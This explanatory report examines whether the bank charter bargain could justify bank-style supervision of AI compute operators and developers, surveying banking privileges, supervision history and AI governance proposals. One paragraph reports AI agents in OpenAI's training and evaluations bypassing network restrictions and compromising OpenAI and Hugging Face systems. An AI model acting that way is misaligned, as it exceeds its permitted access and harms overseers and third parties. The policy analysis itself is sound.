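# The bank charter bargain and the supervision of AI compute operators

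## What is the charter bargain, and why apply it to compute operators?

The charter bargain is the idea that banks in the United States accept intrusive government oversight in exchange for public privileges that most other companies cannot get, such as federal backing for their deposits and a close connection to the central bank. Officials can read a bank's internal reports, question its staff and press its managers to change course, often in confidence and sometimes without citing a broken rule. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed bank-style oversight for AI companies, and some of their proposals cover the companies that run the data centers behind AI models. Those companies have nothing like a bank's privileges, so it is unclear what they would gain by accepting similar oversight.

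### Charters and supervision

A bank charter is the government's permission to operate as a bank, with the powers and duties attached to it. The federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) grants national charters, and state regulators grant their own. Most founders also need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), so they face at least two authorities and a process that can take more than a year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (2025). Either authority can refuse. After the 2008 financial crisis, the FDIC stopped granting insurance and the OCC stopped granting charters, as Zaring (2018) recounts, and hardly anyone could start a bank for most of the next decade.

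Three privileges matter most. Deposit insurance is a federal guarantee that repays depositors, up to a limit, if their bank fails. The discount window lets banks borrow against collateral from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A master account at a Federal Reserve Bank gives its holder direct access to the central bank's payment services. Not every charter brings all three. National trust banks, which mostly hold and manage assets for other people, usually have no deposit insurance, as The FinReg Blog's *Why the OCC’s Stablecoin Charter Push Is Illegal* (2026) points out.

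Supervision is continuing, firm-by-firm oversight in which officials may see internal information and use judgment about what to do with it. It differs from rulemaking, which sets requirements for every firm in a class, and from enforcement, which punishes breaches. Suppose a rule sets the minimum capital a bank must hold. An enforcement lawyer can penalize a bank that falls below the minimum. If a bank is well above the minimum but depends on a few large depositors, a supervisor who notices can tell its managers to fix that and keep asking until they do. Supervisors learn much of what they know through examination, which is the inspection of a firm's books, systems and staff.

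Bank supervisors have wide discretion. Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, notes that Congress told the banking agencies to keep banks safe and sound but never specified how safe. Congress could hardly have demanded perfect safety, since a bank that took no risk would lend very little. Supervisors have therefore decided how safe banks must be, and a new rule does not by itself change their habits. The FDIC's chairman, Hill (2026), made that point to bankers in March while describing a joint proposal with the OCC to define "unsafe or unsound practices", a phrase that examiners have long applied case by case.

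### The bargain in three claims

As an explanation of why banks put up with this, the charter bargain makes three claims:

- The government controls something valuable.
- A firm accepts continuing and discretionary access to its affairs in order to get it.
- The government can withdraw the benefit.

The government can gain control over firms in two ways, and the difference matters for data centers. It can supply something that no private party can match, such as a federal guarantee of deposits. Or it can ban an activity and exempt firms that accept supervision. A bank charter does both. *Reforming the Bank License* (Zaring, 2025) calls limiting who can do banking one of the most important ways to regulate it. A ban costs the Treasury nothing, but it is hardly a bargain if a firm accepts supervision only because it would otherwise have to close.

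The kind of access matters too. Many government programs require recipients to keep records of how they spend the money, but a bank examiner can ask about any part of the firm, without a list of questions set in advance. A benefit gives officials continuing leverage only if they can withdraw it. Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, whereas a cloud company can shut off a customer's remote access at any time.

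Historians and lawyers disagree about whether the bargain describes how bank supervision arose. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, for instance, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, trace supervision to a share of financial risk that the government cannot give up, rather than to terms banks accept in exchange for a license.

### Compute operators and what a supervisor would examine

"Compute" is the computing power needed to train and run AI models, along with the infrastructure that delivers it. A compute operator is a company that runs large AI data centers or chip clusters, for its own models or for customers. A model developer designs and trains the models. One company is often both. Google, for example, builds data centers for its own AI products and also rents out capacity. Other developers depend on operators for most of their compute. The news outlet The Information estimated that Anthropic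 entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026 (cited in Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*).

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what operators could contribute to oversight. It counts companies that use their clusters only in-house as operators, so that no company can avoid oversight by calling its work internal. It favors compute over other inputs of AI development as a point of control because chips are physical things that officials can detect, count and withhold, and because a few large companies run most of them. One operator also serves many developers, so a supervisor would have fewer companies to oversee.

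Four things would occupy a supervisor of compute.

The first is the chip inventory, which records how many advanced chips an operator has and where they are. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues wanted spot checks to test such declarations, and suggested comparing them with a registry of chip sales.

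Physical and cyber security also matter because anyone who copies a trained model's numerical weights has the model. Operators hold the weights of many developers at once, so a security failure at one operator could affect all of its customers.

The supervisor would also want to know who the customers are. Operators already keep billing records, but the customer named on an invoice may not be the real owner of the account.

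Very large workloads are the hardest of the four. An operator can estimate the computation available to a customer by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed achieved and the time. A customer who runs 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days performs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That exceeds the 10²⁶ operations above which the 2023 order required developers to report a training run. But the cluster, with a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, would have been below the order's threshold for reporting clusters, which is one reason to examine workloads as well as data centers.

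Customers could also split a training run among several operators, so Heim and colleagues propose that operators track the rate of use as well as the total. An operator can probably tell training from ordinary use of a finished model by looking at network traffic and chip activity. But it would need to see the customer's code and data to tell which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Special hardware may eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but as of 2024 nobody had fully validated the method in commercial use. An examiner at a data center would therefore learn a lot about how much compute customers use but little about what their models can do.

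### From customer checks to licensed operators

The earliest proposals drew on know-your-customer rules, a narrower part of banking regulation than the charter bargain. These rules require banks to verify their clients' identities, so banks screen clients on the government's behalf. In May 2023 Microsoft called for similar rules for AI, a new agency, and licenses for the most advanced models. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported fears that large companies would use licensing to keep out competitors. Later that year, Egan and Heim developed a version of the know-your-customer rules for compute. Operators would identify customers who used more than a set amount of computation, keep records, look for fraud, and report customers who matched a government-defined high-risk profile.

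Egan and Heim offered operators no reward. They argued that the burden would be light because operators bill by the chip-hour and so already have most of the data. Their proposal did perhaps carry an implicit benefit. Some members of Congress wanted to ban Chinese customers from using controlled chips through the cloud, and Egan and Heim presented identity checks as the better alternative that would let American operators keep the legitimate part of that business.

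By 2024 Heim and colleagues had gone further, arguing that an operator that screens developers for the government needs oversight itself, especially where operator and developer are the same company or close partners and both profit from fast progress. They suggested licensing operators, as governments license those who run critical infrastructure, and requiring compliance to keep the license or get cutting-edge chips. In a footnote on security rules, they mention bank chartering as a model, since a firm cannot accept federally insured deposits without a charter.

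Of these proposals, this comes closest to a charter bargain for compute. Chips are valuable, and operators need new ones every year or two, so a government that could withhold them would have lasting leverage. But the idea takes up only a sentence or so in a long paper, and Heim and colleagues expected that domestic oversight would probably need new legislation.

### The case for supervising developers

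The most developed argument for bank-style supervision concerns model developers. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion to act on it. Supervisors would start with regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more, sit in on internal meetings and review documents about what a model can do. At first they might only share good practice among developers. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

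Wills prefers supervision to fixed rules because many of the gravest risks are still speculative and the technology changes quickly. A detailed rule written today could be both burdensome and useless in two years, whereas supervisors can learn about the risks before they intervene. Wills concedes that officials may defer too much to firms that could hire them at much higher salaries, that they may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that an agency full of company secrets will attract hackers.

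Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Outsiders relying on published reports could not have caught the problem. But the engineers who missed its significance worked at the company, so access alone would not have been enough for a supervisor either.

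In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Wills thinks supervision of frontier developers meets these conditions. Supervision of compute operators may meet them only for some tasks. Ordinary rules and audits seem sufficient for counting chips and checking locks. Recognizing a disguised training run is a better candidate for supervision, because the telltale patterns change as algorithms and hardware change, and evaders could learn from a published rule what to avoid.

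Supervision in finance and nuclear power goes further than in other industries and might be described as dedicated and continuous. Regulators receive information constantly, with large banks filing some reports daily, and particular officials stay with particular firms. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The argument for treating AI the same way is that accidents could be very harmful, conditions change fast, firms have reasons to game predictable checks, and only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so the expense is bearable. One weakness of this argument is that AI lacks the widely accepted measures of risk that finance and nuclear power have. A bigger problem for the charter bargain is that none of these reasons involves a privilege. If danger and the small number of firms explain why examiners supervise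 the largest banks so closely, the privilege of deposit insurance may be irrelevant.

### What the firms would receive

Wills names no privilege either. The proposal would have Congress prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with computing power above a threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would get permission to continue what it now does freely. Wills expects candid firms to earn lighter supervision, but that rewards good behavior by firms already in the system and gives no firm a reason to enter it.

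Later proposals offer more, though mostly to developers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body under government supervision, modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Its staff would examine developers throughout the life of a model. Developers would help write the rules and get an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. Before any statute passed, the government could require compliance from the developers it buys from. Compute operators would pay for the body through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. By July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan of this type that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

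*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the plainest exchange. Developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This is a bargain in which only the government can grant the benefit, but private certifiers would do the inspecting.

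Some firms have promised access without asking for anything in return. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access on a par with employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose moving from voluntary publication to contracts and then to law, note that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks being supervised. The comparison is limited, because outside evaluators at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

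These proposals leave two questions open. What could the US government offer a compute operator that it wants and that officials could take back if it stopped cooperating? And does the government need to offer anything, or could Congress simply require operators to admit examiners?

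## What do banks receive, and what do they accept in return?

Bank privileges are the obvious model for any benefit the government might offer compute operators. Some of them come with the charter. Only banks may take deposits from the public and lend the money out, as Scott (2022) notes in *An Analysis of Bank Charters and Selected Policy Issues*. A federally chartered bank may also lend across the country at the interest rates its home state allows, even in states with lower limits. Officials decide separately whether to grant deposit insurance, access to the discount window and a master account, and they can refuse each one to a bank that already has its charter.

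### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor. The limit applies separately at each bank and to each ownership category, such as single and joint accounts. Someone with $400,000 in a single account therefore has $150,000 uninsured, and can insure it by moving it to a second bank.

Banks pay deposit insurance premiums into a fund that the FDIC manages. The FDIC charges riskier banks higher rates. It applies the rate to a bank's total assets minus its tangible equity, rather than to its insured deposits. If the fund ran short, the FDIC could borrow from the Treasury. A private insurer could also collect premiums, but it might run out of money if many banks failed at once in a nationwide panic.

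Deposit insurance lowers a bank's funding costs because insured depositors have little reason to worry about its loans. Without insurance, a careful depositor would want more interest from a riskier bank and would withdraw the money at the first bad news. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. A bank that makes riskier loans keeps the profit if they succeed, the insurance fund shares the loss if they fail, and insured depositors do not demand more interest for the added risk. Risk-based premiums correct this only to the extent that the FDIC can measure the risk.

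The government has sometimes protected deposits above the insurance limit. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, federal authorities guaranteed all deposits at both banks. Tarullo recounts that officials feared the panic would spread to many other mid-sized banks.

A simple calculation shows what determines the value of deposit insurance to a bank. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of insured deposits, $12 billion of assets and $1 billion of tangible equity. It pays premiums on its assets minus its tangible equity, or $11 billion. The rates and costs below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from bank data.

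| Item | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on deposits | 0.50 percentage points on $10 billion | +$50.0 million |
| Insurance premium | 0.06 percent of $11 billion | −$6.6 million |
| Cost of supervision | Fees, staff and systems | −$12.0 million |
| Net gain | | +$31.4 million |

On these figures, the bank breaks even if insurance saves it about 0.19 percentage points. The actual saving is hard to measure. Customers accept low interest on a checking account partly because the account is convenient, so the gap between deposit rates and market rates overstates what the guarantee contributes. Competition also pushes banks to pass some of the gain on to customers. The cost of supervision is also hard to measure, since the largest part may be the lost profit on loans a bank didn't make because an examiner objected.

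The saving also changes from year to year. Suppose it is 0.10 percentage points in nineteen years out of twenty, but 3 points in the twentieth, when there is a panic. The bank then loses $8.6 million in each ordinary year and gains $281.4 million in the panic year, for an average gain of $5.9 million a year. Such a bank would have reason to complain about supervision in nearly every year and still want to keep its insurance.

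### The discount window

Insurance calms depositors, but a bank can still run short of cash. The Office of Senator Warner's *Bill Summary* (2026), written for a proposed law on the discount window, explains that banks make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw suddenly. Even a bank whose assets exceed its debts may fail to meet withdrawals in a panic, because it cannot quickly sell its loans. The Federal Reserve, or Fed, has lent to banks through the discount window since the Fed was created in 1913 to help prevent bank runs.

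The Fed lends a bank less than its collateral is worth, which protects the Fed if the collateral loses value. If the Fed lent 70 percent of the value of business loans worth $100 million, for example, the bank could borrow $70 million. Banks can pledge many kinds of loans while keeping possession of them, and in September 2026 the Fed made this program simpler to use (Federal Reserve 2026).

These loans are not especially cheap. In March 2020 the Fed cut its rate for sound banks from half a percentage point above its target range for overnight lending between banks to the top of that range. Weaker banks pay a higher rate. In July 2026 the Fed kept the target range at 3.50 to 3.75 percent. A healthy bank can usually find similar terms elsewhere on an ordinary day, so the loans are attractive mainly because the Fed cannot run out of dollars when other lenders stop lending.

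Banks have no right to these loans, however. *Why Supervise Banks?* (Menand 2021) points out that the Fed may cut off a bank's credit without finding that the bank did anything unsafe, or for no reason at all. Many banks also avoid the discount window because they fear that borrowing will look like a sign of distress. American Banker's *Fed's Bowman sets her sights on discount window reform* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, considers the window ineffective and wants it to be a real backstop "instead of a theoretical option". When banks hesitate to borrow, the power to cut off their credit gives officials less leverage than its legal terms suggest.

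### Direct access to payments

When a customer pays someone at another bank, money has to move between the two banks. Banks with master accounts at the Fed can settle these payments directly by transferring balances between their accounts. A payment company without a master account has to go through a partner bank that has one, and depends on that bank staying in business and keeping it as a client. With its own account, the company could settle payments at lower cost and faster or more efficiently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2026).

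Only firms with bank charters and a few other kinds of institution are legally eligible for access to the Fed, which gives payment companies a reason to want a charter. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved trust-bank charters for five firms offering cryptocurrency services, including Circle, Paxos and Ripple. Their applications are fairly good evidence that firms will volunteer for supervision to get a privilege, although a charter has other attractions besides access to the Fed.

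Eligibility does not guarantee a master account. Under the Fed's 2022 guidance, its regional Reserve Banks give the lightest review to applicants with federal deposit insurance. They look harder at uninsured institutions that have federal supervision, and hardest at those with neither. Between December 2022 and May 2026, Reserve Banks approved three applicants that had neither insurance nor federal supervision, and no uninsured applicants that had federal supervision. Institutions without federal deposit insurance held only 4 percent of master accounts in May 2026, and most of those were foreign banks or state credit unions. The Congressional Research Service attributes the Fed's caution to the fact that running the payment services gives it no authority to regulate the firms that use them.

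Custodia Bank, which focuses on cryptocurrency and has a Wyoming charter, challenged this discretion in court. It sued over the delay in deciding on its application for a master account, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City later rejected. Its lawyers relied on the word "shall" in the Monetary Control Act. Custodia Bank's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) stresses that under this law the Fed "shall" provide its services to legally eligible banks outside the Federal Reserve System.

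A district court ruled that the Kansas City Fed did not have to grant Custodia a master account even though the bank was eligible, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026). The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit agreed in October 2025. In March 2026 it declined to rehear the case, though three judges favored rehearing it. Judge Tymkovich dissented from that order in *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2026), objecting to the ruling that Reserve Banks have "unfettered discretion" over applications from state-chartered banks.

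The Supreme Court refused to take the case on November 16, 2026. Its refusal sets no national precedent, but the appeals court's ruling still binds the lower federal courts in six western states, including Wyoming. In those states, a Reserve Bank can withhold much of what makes a state-granted bank charter valuable.

### One privilege on its own

The Fed may soon offer payment access separately from its other services. In May 2026 it proposed a limited "payment account" for institutions that already qualify for a master account. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the proposal would not make any new kind of firm eligible. The account is meant for eligible institutions that may have been deterred by the length and uncertainty of the usual review.

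*Request for Comment on Proposed Establishment of a Payment Account* (Hinkle, Natoli and colleagues, 2026), a Fed staff memo to the Board, sets out the terms of the proposed account. An account holder could settle payments, but it could not borrow from the discount window or overdraw its account, even for a few hours. Its balance would earn no interest and could not exceed $1 billion at the end of the day. The holder also could not use the Fed's automated clearinghouse, a network that handles many payrolls and bills. In return, Reserve Banks would usually decide on an application within 90 days of receiving all the documents.

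The staff gave two reasons for refusing credit. Reserve Banks rely mostly on information from supervisors to judge the risk of lending, and Hinkle and colleagues warn that they might lack this information for some holders of payment accounts. Emergency loans could also encourage these firms to take more risks. The staff proposed to limit the Fed's exposure with software that automatically rejects any payment a firm cannot cover, rather than to examine the firms more closely. Payment access therefore seems to need less supervision than central-bank credit, at least where the Fed can cap its losses this way.

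Payments and cryptocurrency firms asked for the proposal to include more services and fewer controls. Bank trade groups wanted tighter limits, and the Financial Services Forum published a joint letter asking the Fed to cap balances at $500 million. One Fed governor, Michael Barr, voted against the proposal because it lacked sufficient safeguards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The Fed had already given the cryptocurrency firm Kraken a one-year pilot account in March, and a banking trade group criticized the Fed for acting ahead of public comment.

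Christopher Waller, the Fed governor who introduced the idea, has said the rules could be final before the end of 2026, according to American Banker's *Fed advances 'skinny' payment accounts for nonbanks*. The Fed had not issued them by early December. The White House has also asked the Fed to consider more direct access for uninsured banks and nonbank companies. The Fed published no findings by the September 16 deadline, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026).

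### What examiners can see and demand

In return, banks give up most of the privacy that other companies have. Federal law lets the banking agencies read a bank's books and records, take testimony under oath and subpoena witnesses. According to Menand, the agencies also decide whether a bank can open, merge with another or expand its activities, and they can put a bank into receivership without notice or a hearing. In receivership, an official takes over the bank to wind it up.

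Examiners work inside large banks every day. In 1992, a federal appeals court called the relationship between banks and examiners "extensive and informal", because examiners take an interest in every part of a bank's affairs and disputes very rarely end in formal action. Instead, examiners set out their concerns in confidential letters known as "matters requiring attention". Banks can appeal within the agency but hardly ever do, and they cannot take their case to the public because the agencies treat supervisory documents as government property.

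The secrecy helps prevent bank runs, which news of a critical letter could start. But it also makes supervision hard to judge. Tarullo argues that senior officials have trouble monitoring their own examiners, and that Congress and the public have trouble holding those officials to account. Examiners of data centers would see trade secrets and security weaknesses, so they would need similar confidentiality and would probably be just as hard to hold to account.

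The agencies can also act when, in their opinion, a bank has engaged or is about to engage in an "unsafe or unsound" practice, and courts have interpreted this authority broadly. They can order a bank to sell assets, take back bonuses or stop paying dividends. They can also remove its executives, who therefore have a personal reason to cooperate.

Most supervisory requests are not legally binding, but banks usually comply, partly because supervisors can impose formal penalties. Banks probably also comply because they need their supervisors' approval to open branches or buy competitors, which Tarullo regards as an indirect form of supervision. Officials with a say over a compute operator's new chips or power connections could have similar leverage without threatening a shutdown.

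### Sanctions that take the privileges away

The strongest sanctions against a bank withdraw the privileges themselves.

| Privilege | Who can withdraw it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The OCC, or the state regulator for a state bank | The bank must stop operating |
| Deposit insurance | The FDIC | Depositors leave |
| Discount window | The Federal Reserve | The bank loses its emergency lender |
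| Master account | The regional Reserve Bank | The bank must settle payments through another bank |

For a long time federal officials had few other sanctions. Under the banking legislation of the 1860s, the OCC could put a national bank into receivership if it broke certain rules. But Tarullo explains that closing a bank over a modest breach could leave local businesses without credit, so the OCC often let violations pass. An examiner could also demand that a bank stop an imprudent practice that broke no rule, but if the bank refused, the OCC could act only if the bank had also violated the statute and the head of the agency was willing to close it.

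The FDIC had a similar problem. Its original power over an insured bank that persisted in unsafe practices was to end the bank's insurance. Depositors would then have had strong reason to withdraw their money, which could have caused the failure the FDIC wanted to prevent. Bankers could reasonably doubt that the FDIC would use this power except in extreme cases.

Congress later added milder sanctions. In 1966 it let the agencies order banks to stop unsafe or unsound practices, and remove bank officials who had broken the law or engaged in certain unsafe conduct. In 1978 it expanded the removal power and allowed fines. Supervisors could now match the penalty to the problem without affecting depositors.

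None of these milder sanctions takes away a privilege, so Congress could authorize fines, orders and the removal of managers in an industry that gets nothing special from the government. The privileges may explain why banks accept supervision, but much of a supervisor's everyday leverage comes from ordinary legal powers. The same would apply to compute operators. If officials could only cut off a data center's chips or electricity, they would face the OCC's old choice between doing nothing and shutting down a business that many customers depend on.

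### The cutbacks of 2025 and 2026

The agencies decide how forcefully to use their powers, and their approach has changed several times. According to Menand, they retreated from close supervision in the late 1990s and early 2000s, returned to it after the 2008 crisis, and were retreating again by 2021. Banks and their advocates had argued that supervision was opaque and conflicted with the norms of administrative law, and agency officials increasingly agreed.

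President Trump's appointees have loosened supervision further since 2025. In October 2025 the Fed announced plans to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent, and the OCC has shed jobs too. The FDIC and the OCC have also proposed narrowing what examiners can object to. Their definition of "unsafe or unsound practices" would generally cover only conduct likely to materially harm a bank's finances, and the proposal would restrict "matters requiring attention" similarly.

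Tarullo expects supervision to fail when an agency's leaders adopt a light touch or drastically cut its resources. But Tarullo also finds that supervisors under appointees of both parties spent several years mishandling the three large banks that failed in 2023, so reversing the cuts would not be enough. Tarullo thinks efforts to make examiners' work more systematic have discouraged them from using their judgment and imposed needless demands on banks. This partly supports critics of supervision, though it is at least as good a reason to seek better examiners as to have fewer of them.

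Banks kept their privileges as supervision loosened. Deposit insurance was not cut, and in 2026 the Fed made it easier to pledge collateral at the discount window. In September, its vice chair, Philip Jefferson, described further improvements, including coordination with the Federal Home Loan Banks, which also lend to banks (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Jefferson*). The payment account, if the Fed adopts it, would extend one of the privileges to more firms.

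Unlike an ordinary contract, banking law does not tie what banks receive to how closely they are supervised. An administration can send fewer examiners while banks keep every privilege, and a later one can hire more without offering banks anything new, because the examination powers remain in the statutes. A benefit for compute operators could also outlast the supervision they accepted in return, especially if it were hard to reverse. An operator that received a power connection in exchange for inspections would still have the connection after the inspections stopped.

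## Is supervision the price of bank privileges, or does it rest on something else?

If banks can keep their privileges while supervision loosens, the privileges may not be the reason for supervision. Scholars have offered three main explanations of why governments supervise banks. On the payment view, banks must accept supervision in return for public support. On the outsourcing view, banks create money for the government, and supervisors oversee them as contractors. On the harm view, supervisors protect everyone else from the damage that careless or failing banks can do. All three fit much of what bank supervisors do today, but they have very different implications for compute operators, so they are worth testing against how supervision began.

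### Payment for public support

The payment view holds that the government may supervise banks because their profits depend on public support. A bank survives only while people believe their money is safe there, and they believe it largely because the government insures deposits, lends to banks that run short of cash and may rescue them as a last resort. A charter gives a bank access to that support, so the government may attach conditions to it, including continuing supervision.

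Zaring's *The Bank Charter and Its Would-Be Modernizers* describes several scholars who reason this way and want the government to demand more in return for charters. The law professors Robert Hockett and Saule Omarova, who compare financial firms to franchisees, want charter holders to commit to pursuing other government policies as well. Morgan Ricks, another law professor, objects to shadow banks, which do much of the business of banks without charters. These firms can hope for a government rescue without going through the chartering process or holding the financial cushions required of banks, so on this view they receive public support without giving anything in return.

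Zaring doubts that charters work as these scholars would like. The OCC mostly asks whether a bank's founders are "fit and proper", meaning experienced, adequately funded and unlikely to break the law. Lawyers say it also examines the business plan closely, but when it rejects an application it does not claim to be pursuing wider public goals. Zaring also considers bargaining over charters a throwback to when governments chartered companies to build bridges and turnpikes, since agencies now mostly write general rules.

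This answer works well against the claim that the OCC trades charters for public commitments, but less well against the charter bargain itself, because a bargain can have standard terms. In any case, Hockett, Omarova and Ricks are mostly arguing about what the government should demand, not why supervision began.

### Oversight of contractors

Menand prefers an "outsourcing model" of banking, in which a bank carries out a public task on the government's behalf. Menand rejects the "licensing model", which treats a bank as an ordinary private business with a license, a middleman that borrows from savers and lends to people who need money. Under the licensing model, the government steps in because banking is prone to panics and other market failures, and it owes a bank the same procedural protections as any other company.

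The argument has four steps. First, banks create money. When a bank lends someone $10,000, it adds that amount to the borrower's account, and the borrower can spend it much like cash. In 2020, bank deposits totaled about $15 trillion, while cash totaled only about $1.8 trillion. Second, the power to create dollars belongs to the government. The Constitution gives Congress the power to coin money and regulate its value, and private firms that issue more dollars reduce the value of the government's own. Third, legislators chose to delegate this power to many privately owned banks. They feared that politicians would print too much money or steer it to their friends, and that the managers of a single national bank would become too powerful. Finally, a government that delegates a public power must watch how private managers use it and be able to replace them.

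The two views differ on what a bank would have to give up to escape supervision. On the payment view, it could in principle give up only its deposit insurance and central-bank loans. On the outsourcing view, it would also have to stop creating money. Menand accordingly treats deposit insurance and the discount window as ways of backing money that banks issue for the public, rather than as favors to banks. Hockett and Omarova fall between the two views. Menand counts them as allies because they too emphasize the creation of money, but points out that they extend the franchise idea to the whole financial system and do not use it to explain supervision.

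### Protection against harm

Tarullo relies on two more familiar arguments, that deposit insurance creates moral hazard and that a failing bank hurts people who had no stake in it. The failure may bring down the bank's creditors. Depositors may run from similar banks, as they did after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. If the bank sells assets in a hurry, it pushes down their price and weakens every other firm that holds them. If enough banks stop lending, sound businesses cannot borrow and a recession deepens. The bank's shareholders do not bear these wider losses, so they have too little reason to prevent them.

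These arguments justify some kind of regulation, but Tarullo needs a further argument to justify supervision. The Environmental Protection Agency can measure what comes out of a smokestack, but nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure. Rules therefore apply to things officials can measure, such as capital. A bank can obey those rules and still become much riskier, because outsiders cannot see how good its loans are and its managers can change its holdings quickly. Supervisors have to look inside the bank and use judgment to keep it from defeating the purpose of the rules.

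Only the moral hazard argument for supervision depends on bank privileges. Even without deposit insurance, bank failures would hurt bystanders, and probably more often, since runs would be more common.

Conti-Brown and Vanatta come closest to this view, though they distrust any single explanation. In their account, private owners manage the everyday risks of banking, and the public is responsible for the rest. Supervisors manage the public's share, and each generation renegotiates how large it should be. Conti-Brown and Vanatta call this a "corporatist bargain", but the bargain is over who bears the risk, not what a bank owes in return for its license.

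### New York's experiments

According to Menand, New York invented bank supervision between 1829 and 1851, and it began with something very like a bargain. Each bank then issued its own notes, which people used as cash and which the bank promised to redeem in gold or silver coin. The charters of most of the state's banks were about to expire, and many legislators distrusted paper money too much to renew them without some protection for the public. Some wanted shareholders to be personally liable without limit. When bankers objected, Governor Martin Van Buren proposed making the banks responsible for one another instead.

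Under the Safety Fund Act of 1829, each newly chartered bank paid 3 percent of its capital into a state fund to repay the notes and deposits of failed banks. Three commissioners visited each bank every four months and could question its staff under oath. If a bank was insolvent or had broken the law, they could ask a court to stop it. At first the governor chose one commissioner and the banks chose the other two.

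The act bears on Menand's strongest argument against the payment view, which is about timing. Federal supervision began in 1863, fifty years before the discount window and seventy before federal deposit insurance, so it cannot have begun in exchange for either. In New York, however, the same statute introduced both supervision and insurance. The banks financed the insurance themselves, which made it weaker than a federal guarantee, but no bank could have arranged it alone. Van Buren said that supervision would "preserve the fund" as well as steady the currency. The charters were valuable too. *The Evolution of Bank Chartering* (Calomiris 2020) describes early bank charters as special privileges that legislatures gave to the politically powerful, often with some monopoly power.

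The Free Banking Act of 1838 is a harder test for the view that banks accept supervision in exchange for privileges, because it opened banking to anyone who met its terms. A founder no longer needed friends in the legislature, only $100,000 of capital and government bonds to deposit with the state as backing for the bank's notes. If banks accepted supervision simply in exchange for a scarce privilege, it should have weakened once the privilege became common, and at first it did. The act provided for no regular inspections, although a creditor or shareholder with at least $1,000 at stake could ask a judge to have the bank examined.

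Within two years, though, New York had put the new banks under the commissioners as well. By 1847 the state comptroller, who had taken over the commissioners' work, had closed 30 of the 117 banks founded under the act. In 1851 the state created a permanent banking department. Menand argues persuasively that legislators needed someone to supervise bankers because they could no longer choose ones they trusted.

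Officials at the time gave reasons that fit all three views. Millard Fillmore, who was New York's comptroller before he became president, called furnishing the currency "an exclusive privilege granted by the State" and concluded that the state had to protect people from loss. Massachusetts largely copied New York but went further. If the commissioners said a bank's condition was "hazardous to the public", a judge had to issue an injunction before hearing any evidence. The state's highest court upheld that power in 1839, reasoning that it kept mismanaged banks from becoming dangerous, so the harm view is about as old as bank supervision.

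### National banks and their notes

Congress adopted the New York model during the Civil War, after banks in nearly every state had stopped redeeming their notes in coin and the Treasury had begun printing paper money. The National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864 offered federal charters to anyone who had enough capital and would accept examination. A national bank deposited US government bonds with the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, and received notes worth 90 percent of the bonds' value. A bank that deposited $100,000 in bonds could lend $90,000 in notes while still collecting interest on the bonds.

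The right to issue federally backed notes was already a privilege much like deposit insurance, although a national bank had to buy bonds first. Calomiris points out that those bonds, additional reserves and the credit of the US government all backed the notes, so people accepted them at face value. State bank notes had traded at a discount that grew with distance from the issuing bank. Menand's chronology rules out the discount window and the FDIC as the origin of federal supervision, but it does not rule out an earlier privilege such as this one.

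Congress also made it expensive to refuse a national charter. In 1865 it imposed a 10 percent tax on state banknotes, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1869. The number of state banks fell from about 1,500 in 1862 to fewer than 250 by 1868. The tax makes it hard to say how many banks thought a national charter was worth the supervision that came with it, since many were choosing between that charter and closing.

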